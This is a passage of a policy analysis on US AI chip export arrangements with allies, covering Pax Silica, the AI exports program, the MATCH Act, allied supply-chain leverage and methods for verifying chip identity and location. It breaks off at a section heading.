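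The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and contains no chip numbers, purchase targets or deadlines. Its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which includes chips, but the declaration does not define a trusted partner. The signatories also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on sensitive technology, and they intend to strengthen investment security. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, though he considers it worthwhile.

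In November 2026 the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions and to risks to their regulatory autonomy. They also disagreed with the Americans over the term "superintelligence". Germany and the EU had joined Pax Silica in June, but no EU country was among the ten that signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom.

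The new declaration proposes five working groups, including one on technology security. The initiative's funding is unclear. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The State Department has also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo cryptographically, starting in Panama. That system would check shipments in transit but would not track chips after delivery to a data centre.

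Singapore's experience is the best test so far of what membership in Pax Silica is worth. Singapore was a founding signatory, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration on a Sunday. The next day, Johnson reported, the Commerce Department announced that chip sales to Singapore and four other countries would need licences. Signing both agreements had not protected Singapore's access. The State Department runs Pax Silica, while the Commerce Department issued the rule, so the timing may have been poor coordination rather than a deliberate snub.

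### The American AI Exports Program

Unlike Pax Silica, which appeals to partnership, the American AI Exports Program is a sales campaign. The White House announced the program in July 2025 to discourage countries from building on Chinese AI. The Commerce Department selects groups of companies, called consortia, that each offer a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. The government then helps the consortia sell these packages abroad.

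*What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, sets out the conditions in the program's call for proposals. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally come from American production. The models should come from American-owned and American-controlled companies. Chinese companies cannot take part, and a consortium cannot use open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) from China.

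Foreign companies can join a consortium, but they can be the lead supplier of hardware, infrastructure or models only by exception and only in their home country. GPPi gives the example of Mistral, a French AI company, which could supply the models in a package for France if American companies supplied the chips and most of the rest. The exception would not let Mistral do the same in Germany. An ally that used the exception would get a protected place for its own company at home in return for using American products for most of the other layers.

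In exchange, consortia become eligible for financing support, preferential export licensing and diplomatic help. These benefits go to the seller, so a buyer gains only indirectly. They are also uncertain, because a federal notice makes all such help conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026). The Commerce Department has wide discretion in choosing consortia, and GPPi found no clear criteria or scoring system.

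The department received 78 applications and announced the first 33 consortia in November 2026. By then the programme had been renamed American SI Exports, short for "Super Intelligence". Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the chosen groups will get priority in export reviews. From 30 November, companies could apply to pursue specific sales abroad, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) on the Chinese news site 新浪网. The programme has produced a list of approved sellers but has had almost no time to deliver chips.

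Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. GPPi shares this doubt but also sees a risk that Washington could let a European country have a restricted product only if it bought the rest of the package from American companies too. Most European buyers do not currently need a licence for chips, so the threat would be much stronger if Washington brought back wider licensing.

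### Comparing the terms

The table covers the agreements with individual governments and the EU. The investment figures are pledges, and several of the chip numbers come from companies or press reports rather than from the agreements.

| Buyer | Chips | Money | Security terms | Who operates the data centres | Does the text bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | At least $40 billion of purchases intended | $600 billion of investment in the US expected from companies | Requirements in line with American ones | Not stated | No |
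| UAE | Reportedly up to 500,000 a year; up to 35,000 GB300s authorised for G42 | $1.4 trillion pledged to the US, plus US data centres to match those in the UAE | Closer regulations, protection against diversion, reporting | Mostly American companies | Full terms unpublished; licence conditions bind |
| Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand planned; up to 35,000 GB300s authorised for Humain | Almost $1 trillion pledged to the US | Government assurances, security rules, reporting | Humain and American partners | Full terms unpublished; licence conditions bind |
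| South Korea | More than 260,000 planned | $350 billion pledged to the US, mainly for lower tariffs | General cooperation | Korean government and companies | No |
| Japan | No number | $550 billion pledged to the US, mainly for lower tariffs | General cooperation | Not stated | No |
| United Kingdom | Up to 120,000 planned | About £31 billion from American companies to Britain | General cooperation | Nscale, Microsoft and others | No |

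Investment in the United States is the most common concession, but the amounts vary widely relative to the size of each economy. The UAE's pledge is about two and a half times its annual economic output, while South Korea's is about a fifth and the EU's about 3%. Such pledges often include investments that companies had already planned, so the real cost is probably lower than the amount pledged in every case. Only the UAE's terms explicitly match data centres at home with data centres in America. The EU's statement says only that European companies "are expected to invest" $600 billion, which is not a promise by the government.

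Closer alignment with American security rules also appears in the EU statement, the Emirati terms and, more loosely, Pax Silica. This could be a greater burden on a government than a purchase, because American rules change often. The EU said it would "adopt and maintain" requirements in line with those of the United States, but did not specify whether it meant the requirements as of August 2025, which have since changed, or whatever Washington requires at any given time. Under the second reading, the EU has offered to follow rules it has no part in writing.

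The terms for G42 and the exports programme explicitly exclude Chinese equipment. The EU statement mentions only "destinations of concern", and the Pax Silica Declaration does not name China. American operation of the data centres is required mainly in the Gulf.

On the whole, close allies got better terms than wealthy partners. South Korean organisations will own all of the 260,000 chips in Nvidia's plan, whereas G42 was to receive only a fifth of the chips going to the UAE. Korean buyers did not have to wait for a licence or report to the Commerce Department. But these advantages came from the export rules, and the agreements added little to them. The UAE negotiated for specific quantities and received licences for at least some of them. An ally that relies on not needing a licence has no comparable document to cite if the rules change.

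### Conditions that already involve checking

Some governments have already accepted checks on chips after delivery. The clearest cases are G42 and Humain, whose authorisations depend on reporting to the US government. If either company fails to report, the Commerce Department can refuse its next licence. A milder version requires American cloud companies to file reports on the chips they send to Southeast Asia.

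The EU may have agreed to similar terms without spelling them out. CEPA suggests that security requirements "in line with" American ones could come to include inspections, regular reporting and approval of individual sites. No public document commits the EU to any of these. But the United States promised to help with exports only "once such requirements are in place", so it can argue that its own obligation has not yet begun, and it has a strong say in what would meet that condition.

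All of these checks depend on people. A company counts its chips and sends in a report, and an inspector may visit to check it. The reports arrive only as often as the licence requires. These checks can work reasonably well for a few large sites such as the Abu Dhabi campus, where hundreds of thousands of missing chips would be hard to hide. They work less well for a few hundred chips spread among many small buyers.

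## What leverage and alternatives do allies have?

American chip companies depend on allied and friendly countries for lithography machines, memory, chemicals and fabrication. Those countries' governments could in principle withhold these things if Washington restricted their access to chips. The bargaining power this gives them depends on how much withholding would harm the ally and how soon it would harm the American side.

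### What allies could withhold

No ally has ever cut off American chip companies, so the costs and delays in this table are rough inferences from how the industry works.

| What the country could withhold | Main cost to the country | How soon it would hurt American AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines (Netherlands) | ASML's business, and the American parts it needs | A year or more for new machines; weeks to months for servicing |
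| Other equipment and materials (Japan) | Customers, who would look for other suppliers | Weeks to months for chemicals; longer for machines |
| High-bandwidth memory (South Korea) | Sales to its best customers, and its own supply of AI chips | Weeks to months |
| Fabrication (Taiwan) | Its largest industry and American military support | Weeks |
| Electricity and land | Foreign investment and local computing services | Hours for local data centres; little effect elsewhere |
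| Capital and market access | Higher tariffs, and worse or dearer services for its own users | Months to years |

The Netherlands appears to have one of the strongest positions, because ASML has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. ASML makes only about 70 a year, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries, the machines already in Taiwan and the United States would keep running, and the move would mostly hurt new factories. The government could do harm sooner by withdrawing the engineers ASML stations with its machines. But an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the EUV light source, and ASML builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, so Washington could retaliate by stopping ASML's production.

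Japan supplies wafers, chemicals and production equipment. Chip factories use up chemicals continuously, so a shortage would hurt them quickly. In 2019, Japan tightened export controls on three chipmaking materials that South Korea needed. South Korea responded by funding domestic suppliers and buying elsewhere, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. American buyers would probably do the same if Japan restricted exports to them, and Japanese companies might never win all of them back.

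The AI boom has made South Korea's position in the memory chip market more valuable, and Micron, the American producer, could not quickly replace the output of SK Hynix and Samsung. However, halting exports would hurt the Korean companies, which make much of their money from this trade. It would also delay delivery of the 260,000 Nvidia chips that Korean buyers plan to purchase.

Taiwan could do the most damage by stopping TSMC's production, but it is the least likely to try because it relies on American weapons and political support against a possible Chinese attack. TSMC's factories in Arizona will gradually weaken Taiwan's bargaining position further.

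An allied government would do American AI companies little harm by cutting off electricity to local data centres, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. The government has more to bargain with before construction, when a company still wants the site and the grid connection. It could ask for a share of the computing power or guarantees of service. Once the company has built the data centre, cutting the power would mostly hurt local users and discourage future investors.

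A large market can be more useful. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea make binding commitments to buy AI systems from one another, which would give their companies steady customers. Those commitments would take years to affect American suppliers. Capital gives allies less leverage than it once did, because Japan, South Korea and others have already pledged hundreds of billions of dollars in their trade deals.

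### How the Netherlands and Japan followed US controls

The Netherlands had a chance to use its leverage between 2022 and 2024, when the US government wanted it to stop ASML from selling certain deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines to China. These machines are less advanced than EUV machines but can still make chips down to about 7 nanometres. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, reconstructed the negotiations from interviews with former American and Dutch officials.

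The United States restricted 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and then asked its allies to do the same. President Biden raised the matter with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal that month. In June 2023 the Netherlands announced licence requirements for ASML's most advanced immersion machines. Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment took effect in July.

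That October, the United States went further and claimed authority over some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories. US export rules normally cover a foreign product only if American content makes up more than a set share of its value. For these machines, BIS reduced that share to zero, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under US rules. The Netherlands adopted matching controls in September 2024, after which the US controls no longer applied to Dutch exports.

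There is some evidence of Dutch influence. The United States put its own companies at a disadvantage by restricting them first, which a senior Commerce Department official called a "down payment" to win allied support. The Netherlands also let ASML keep shipping for months after the deal. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

Dylan nevertheless concludes that the Dutch had little leverage. The two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Netherlands revoked licences for the most advanced machines in January 2024 after American complaints. None of the former American officials said that fear of Dutch retaliation had held them back. They could have extended US jurisdiction from the start, and one called that option a "pistol on the table". They delayed mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances.

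These officials were describing their own decisions and may have found it flattering to present restraint as a choice. But their account fits the dates, since each tightening of the Dutch rules followed an American request or rule. The Netherlands seems to have influenced the timing and gained ASML a profitable year, without changing the outcome.

Some officials had worried that allied companies would design American parts out of their products, which would have reduced US leverage over time. An ally may therefore gain more from gradually becoming able to do without American parts than from threatening a cut-off it could not sustain.

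### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would replace this kind of negotiation with a deadline for the Netherlands, Japan and other equipment-making countries to match US controls on sales to China and a few other countries. If they refused, the US government would have to apply its own controls to their companies.

The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the version that went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April, sets out the procedure.

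| Time after the Act becomes law | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Immediately | US officials begin asking allies to adopt matching controls |
| 90 days | They identify the equipment and Chinese factories that need controls |
| 120 days | They report to Congress on the diplomacy |
| 240 days | They certify that all allied suppliers have matched the controls, or list those that have not |
| Up to 300 days | The latest deadline, if the Commerce Secretary grants the single 60-day extension |
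| Five years | The Act expires |

For countries on the list, the Commerce Department would have to restrict exports of the most important equipment to China and ban sales of any covered item to China's advanced chip factories. Companies would need a licence to service equipment in those factories, including through remote troubleshooting and software updates. Covered items include foreign equipment containing chips presumably made with American technology, a definition that almost any modern machine would meet.

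The penalties fall on companies rather than governments. Officials would write to the heads of equipment makers to warn them of penalties under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each criminal violation. Civil fines can reach $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

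An ally could escape the American controls by adopting its own, but the American controls would return within 60 days of a US finding that the ally had materially weakened its version. The US could base that finding on how the ally handles licence applications. This would seem to rule out a repeat of 2023, when the Netherlands imposed controls but then licensed the shipments.

The Act would also make it harder for allies to resist together. If Japan complied and the Netherlands did not, the new export restrictions would apply to Dutch but not Japanese equipment. Each government would have a reason to settle early, even if all would do better by holding out.

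Allies may have won some concessions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June proposal to add the Act to the annual defence bill, would have required officials to consult allies when choosing the equipment. Both House texts also exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China. This would protect the plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run there, though it would also benefit the American equipment makers that supply them.

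The Dutch government has fought the bill openly. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing in November that his government was working to stop it (The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026). The Hague considers the US attempt to curb ASML's exports unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Joining the American-led Pax Silica initiative did not settle the dispute. The Dutch trade minister signed its declaration in Washington in June, the same week his government was lobbying against the bill (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026).

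ASML could lose substantial revenue under the proposed U.S. MATCH Act. China accounts for about a fifth of the company's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). An earlier article, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. JPMorgan estimated that the controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). These estimates depend on which machines the final law covers and whether ASML could sell them elsewhere.

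The bill has had wide support in Congress. The House committee passed it by 36 votes to 8 in April, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that favours it. In a June letter, a coalition asked Congress to adopt the Chip Security Act, as well as the MATCH Act to stop China from developing its own advanced chips (FDD Action, 2026). China objected in July, and its embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

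On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released a defence bill that includes the MATCH Act and new requirements for companies to track their chips. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported that the House could vote that week. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them that this version of the MATCH Act was softer than the original but would still block several advanced tools that companies can currently sell to China. The deadlines may have changed too, since 葉 had reported that allies would have 150 days to comply, not 240. If the bill became law at the end of December with the House deadlines, allies would have until late August 2027, or late October with the extension.

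### Is it worth building a position in the supply chain?

Despite the Dutch experience, many people still advise middle powers to build positions like ASML's. A middle power is a country with a substantial economy that cannot match the United States or China in AI. They argue that such a country could not afford the whole supply chain but might dominate one part that everyone needs. The large powers would then hesitate to cut it off, and the position would earn money even if the government never used it as a threat.

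Dylan argues that such a position gives real leverage only under three conditions: the large power has no easy substitute, it would lose more from a cut-off than the middle power, and the middle power can survive retaliation long enough to matter. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably not the other two. The United States could answer a halt in ASML's deliveries through trade, finance or defence, and the Netherlands depends on it in all three.

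Several allies acting together would come closer. If the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea all refused to supply the American industry, Washington would find it much harder to punish them or replace their products. But they would have to share the losses and trust one another not to make separate deals, and the MATCH Act would reward whichever country settled first.

Brookings prefers to treat these positions as a reason for both sides to show restraint, and warns that using them to apply pressure would invite a confrontation. It expects Washington to react to a joint effort by middle powers even if they make no explicit threat, perhaps with licence conditions on chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts or pressure through security relationships.

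This milder use of supply-chain positions seems more realistic for allies. They can ask for consultation, longer deadlines and exemptions, as the Netherlands and South Korea have reason to do now, but they probably can't force Washington to sell them chips. Their positions also expose them to US pressure, because Congress would have little reason to write a MATCH Act if ASML and Tokyo Electron did not make machines that China wants.

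### Alternatives to American chips

Allies have several alternatives to fall back on, but most of them still depend on American technology.

#### Domestic and European chips

Allied companies can design useful chips for running finished models. FuriosaAI, a South Korean company, sells one called RNGD that does about 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of roughly 4,100, about a quarter of an H100's. The chip could serve many ordinary government uses, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, so South Korea would still depend on Taiwan for supply. No European company sells a chip for training large models at close to Nvidia's scale.

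Brookings suggests supporting manufacturers such as Samsung and Rapidus, which plans to make advanced chips in Japan, and designing chips specifically for running models in industry. It accepts that neither measure would close the gap at the frontier. A new factory takes years to build and would still need tools and software that fall under US export rules.

#### Chinese chips

In a roadmap from September 2025, Huawei promised that its Ascend 950, due in 2026, would do 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That would give the chip a TPP of about 8,000, half an H100's and less than a quarter of a B200's. A buyer with enough electricity could make up much of the difference by using more chips, if the software and the network between the chips worked well.

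The supply of Chinese chips is a larger problem. Chinese companies have smuggled in hundreds of thousands of American chips, which suggests that Huawei and its rivals can't meet demand at home. BIS warned in 2025 that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risks breaking US export controls, and an allied buyer might also lose access to American suppliers. For a treaty ally, Chinese chips would be a last resort, and buying them would create a new dependence on Beijing.

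Chinese models are a more practical option. Companies in China publish several that anyone can download and run on Nvidia chips, and a downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer stops releasing new models. Users still have to check the copy for security problems.

#### Older hardware

Chips that an ally already owns would keep working, but a ministry would need about 2.3 H100s, and more electricity, to match each newer B200. The gap grows with each new generation of chips, and broken chips need replacements.

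Brookings recommends that middle powers buy and maintain joint reserves of advanced chips. A reserve of 10,000 H100s would have cost about $340 million for the chips alone at their 2022 price. That is cheap compared with a frontier training cluster, but chips in storage lose value quickly. A government would do better to run the chips and have a plan to move essential services onto them in an emergency.

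#### Renting from abroad

Access from abroad can end suddenly. In June 2026, according to Brookings, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The directive covered models rather than rented chips, but cloud customers face the same risk.

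Using several providers helps if one raises its prices or runs short of capacity, but it helps much less against a US government order if all of them are American or rely on American chips.

#### Pooled facilities

Allies can share the cost of large data centres. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robots and industry and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. The EU's seven planned gigafactories would be larger.

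Even so, the roughly €30 billion planned for gigafactories is small compared with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. The Commission hoped in February 2025 to provide €20 billion, but its tender offers at most €10 billion, partly from national budgets. Brookings blames the smaller offer on rivalry between member states over where the facilities will be built and which companies will benefit.

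Pooling gives allies more control over who uses the chips and may get them a better price. It does not free them from American suppliers, as Noetra shows. Pooling could also cause friction with Washington. In August 2026, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter that described Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Brookings thinks the letter was aimed mainly at a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could cover a purely allied project. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

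### Import the best AI, or keep a choice?

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that allies should concentrate on securing imports of the best AI. His main reason is that a company with weaker AI may lose to foreign rivals, and a government with weaker AI may fail to stop attackers who have stolen a better model. He argues that middle powers can't build frontier systems themselves, because American and Chinese developers will have expanded by the time middle powers catch up with today's systems.

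He worries most about a national AI company that seems promising but never reaches the frontier. Its government may keep funding it for years and push ministries and firms to use its inferior products. By the time the failure is obvious, other countries may have secured better terms for imports.

Leicht proposes a different protection for each risk. To avoid being overcharged, a buyer should be able to switch between models. To avoid shortages, it should spread its purchases across countries and providers and have some computing capacity at home. For the rare case of a complete cut-off, it needs secure data centres for national security work and a somewhat weaker model from a close ally. He thinks an exporter would hesitate to cut off an ally because the damage to its reputation and its companies would last for years.

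Brookings gives more weight to that last danger. Its strongest argument is that a country may keep its formal independence while losing control of the systems its hospitals, industry and armed forces need. A contract with an American company gives limited protection because the US government can order the company to stop. Brookings therefore wants middle powers to have enough computing power, models and industrial data of their own to refuse bad terms, while still importing most frontier technology.

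South Korea's record offers some support for this view. The country produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, according to its science ministry. Brookings acknowledges that the Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones, so they are better evidence for a fallback than for a replacement.

The disagreement is mainly about how large that fallback should be. Leicht would give domestic AI companies limited support that doesn't interfere with imports. Brookings thinks a credible joint programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but admits that the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions.

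The June 2026 suspension weakens Leicht's case that exporters will avoid a cut-off, although it was temporary and American users lost access too. But the money available would buy something closer to his fallback than to the Brookings programme. For now, an ally's most realistic outside option is a modest supply of chips on its own soil, running models it has already downloaded. That is enough to keep essential services going for a few years, provided nobody abroad can switch the chips off.

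## How does a chip prove what it is and where it is, and how good is the proof?

Nvidia already sells chips that can sign attestations, and engineers have built early versions of a check that uses timing to verify a chip's location. The evidence on how well these two methods would catch smugglers comes mostly from simulations and expert judgement.

### Identifying the chip

Attestation uses two matching numbers called keys. The chip signs a message with its secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The check has six steps.

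1. In the factory, the maker sets a secret key in the chip's root of trust, a protected area that signs messages without releasing the key.
2. The maker issues a certificate, which is its own signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. After the sale, the verifier (the party whose server judges the reply) sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
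4. The chip measures its firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. The measurement is a short fingerprint computed from the firmware, and changing any part of the firmware would change the fingerprint.
5. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprint together and returns them with its certificate.
6. The verifier checks that the certificate is genuine and still valid, that the signature is correct, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the fingerprint matches firmware the maker has approved.

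If *n* is the random number, *m* the fingerprint and *k* the secret key, the chip sends back *m* and the signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *n*, *m*). The verifier uses the public key to confirm that whoever made *s* held *k* and signed exactly that *n* and *m*. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because nobody knew *n* until the verifier chose it.

Nvidia offers this check in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for data centres. Nvidia says a small program on the customer's server collects the measurements, the chip signs them, and an Nvidia server compares them with reference values that Nvidia produces with the firmware. The check returns a pass or a fail, and runs daily or whenever the customer asks. The service monitors three generations of chips but attests only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, so the service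 can't attest many of the chips that allies already own.

Other companies can act as verifier, but they still need data from Nvidia. Intel sells a service that can check an Nvidia chip's evidence with a verifier the customer runs locally. That verifier gets its reference values and the chip's certificate status from Nvidia.

Passing an attestation check is strong evidence that a genuine chip, running approved firmware, answered after the verifier sent the challenge, and it is better evidence than a serial number on a label. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors check serial numbers first, then confirm the result by asking a powered-on chip for a signed reply.

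Passing attestation doesn't show what a chip is being used for or where it is. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, attestation typically confirms that the right hardware is present without checking the program that runs on it. The chip can also sign equally well in Shenzhen or Singapore.

The proof also depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but telling apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model could be much harder. O'Gara and colleagues consider strong protection against tampering essential, because the attackers could include governments.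 Software updates can't strengthen the physical protection of chips already in the field.

### Turning a reply time into a distance

To find out where the chip is, the verifier times the reply and works out how far from the server the chip could be at most:

**distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2**

The round-trip time runs from when the server sends its challenge to when the signed reply arrives. Part of it is processing time, which the chip spends preparing and signing the reply. The rest is travel time, and half of that is the time for one direction.

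Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, even with no processing time, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a round trip would take at least about 17 milliseconds. A round trip to southern Hainan, roughly 2,000 km away, would take at least about 13.

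The reply therefore rules out mainland China and Hainan by a wide margin. It doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore, because a 600 km radius also includes Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, considers locating a chip anywhere in the world unsolved in several respects. Showing that a chip is outside a restricted country is much easier, and IAPS thinks chip designers should probably add that ability as soon as possible.

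The verifier can safely subtract only the processing time that the chip is certain to need. If signing takes at least 1 millisecond, the signal had at most 3 milliseconds to travel and the limit falls from 600 km to 450 km. But if the verifier subtracts more time than the chip used, it will calculate too short a distance and may clear a chip that it shouldn't. Subtracting nothing is always safe. The verifier should also assume that the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, which no link can exceed. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about 200 km per millisecond, which would reduce the 600 km limit to 400 km, but some links are faster than fibre.

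A slow reply proves very little, because a chip in the next street might take 30 milliseconds to respond if the network is busy or the route is roundabout. Timing can therefore confirm that a chip is in a permitted location but can't prove that it isn't. A verifier can narrow down the location by using several servers. Each quick reply puts the chip inside a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

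IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to between about 10 km and 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and the conditions. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but it may not be enough to distinguish Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait.

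### Allies close to China and Russia

The example works well because Singapore is far from China. The table shows how quickly a reply must arrive to rule out a particular city, using approximate straight-line distances and the speed of light in a vacuum.

| Trusted server in | City to rule out | Distance | Reply must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 17 ms |
| Tokyo | Shanghai | 1,750 km | 12 ms |
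| Fukuoka | Shanghai | 900 km | 6 ms |
| Seoul | Weihai | 430 km | 2.9 ms |
| Helsinki | St Petersburg | 300 km | 2.0 ms |
| Taipei | Fuzhou | 250 km | 1.7 ms |

Taiwan, which is not a treaty ally, is the hardest case. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Taipei in 4 milliseconds, the chip could still be in Fuzhou, Xiamen or elsewhere along a long stretch of the Chinese coast. To rule out Fuzhou, the reply has to arrive within 1.7 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. A reply from Kaohsiung, about 300 km south of Taipei, can't arrive that quickly, because light takes 2 milliseconds to make the round trip. The Taipei server therefore could not tell a chip legitimately in Kaohsiung from one diverted to Fujian.

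A second server in Kaohsiung would solve most of this problem. Excluding signing time, an honest chip 20 km away could reply in a fraction of a millisecond, while a chip in Xiamen, some 300 km away, would need at least 2 milliseconds. The verifier would also have to know the signing time more precisely than in Singapore, because each millisecond of uncertainty adds 150 km to the possible distance. That is small when the city to rule out is 2,600 km away, but it is more than half the distance between Taipei and Fuzhou.

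Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of trusted servers near places with a high risk of diversion. Finland and South Korea would need them because of their location, even if their companies never diverted a chip. Someone would also have to guard the servers, because a verifier can't rely on measurements from a server that an adversary controls.

### GPS, cameras and inspectors

GPS is far more precise than timing. IAPS puts its accuracy at about 3 to 100 metres, compared with 50 to 500 metres for network mapping, which works out a device's position from nearby network equipment such as mobile masts and wifi routers. Phones use both. But GPS signals are weak indoors, so they are hard to receive in a data centre, and network mapping would typically require at least an antenna on the chip. More importantly, both methods depend on outside signals that are easy to falsify, and IAPS advises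 against relying on either one alone when the owner has a reason to cheat.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compared the options more systematically. It sorted them into five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which covers GPS, network mapping and timing. It then assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. All the other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

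Avellar and Grunewald rated methods that BIS could have working within about a year. Their ratings appear here next to CSET's verdicts.

| Method | Precision | Effectiveness rating | Burden on the owner | Meets CSET's four criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Exact | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Delay-based verification | About 10–1,000 km | High | Not invasive | Yes |
| Sending in a chip on request | Within a day or two's travel | High | Relatively invasive | No |
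| Video | Exact if the footage is genuine | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| GPS | About 3–100 m | Not rated | Not rated | No |
| Network mapping | About 50–500 m | Not rated | Not rated | No |

The ratings are expert judgements, not trial results. The two groups agree on inspections and timing but disagree about asking owners to send in chips. Under that scheme, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald argue this would not be much of a burden, since data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. CSET's stricter view seems right for professional smugglers, though a random request could still catch a careless smuggler.

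An on-site inspection gives the most detail, and the inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including a missing one. But inspectors are expensive, and people can deceive them. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had misled inspectors about equipment already on its way to China.

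Video costs less than a visit and has a long history in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps cameras in tamper-indicating containers at nuclear sites. But generative AI has made video less trustworthy, so Avellar and Grunewald would have an auditor direct the camera with unpredictable requests. They also draw a lesson from Iraq, where the IAEA relied heavily on inspecting facilities and missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Inspecting a company's declared data centres likewise won't reveal any undeclared ones.

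Both studies broadly recommend timing as the routine check, with inspectors visiting when something looks wrong. For an allied government, this would mean fewer foreign inspectors in its data centres than under a system based on visits alone, but more continuous reporting to someone outside the country.

### From a prototype to Nvidia's software

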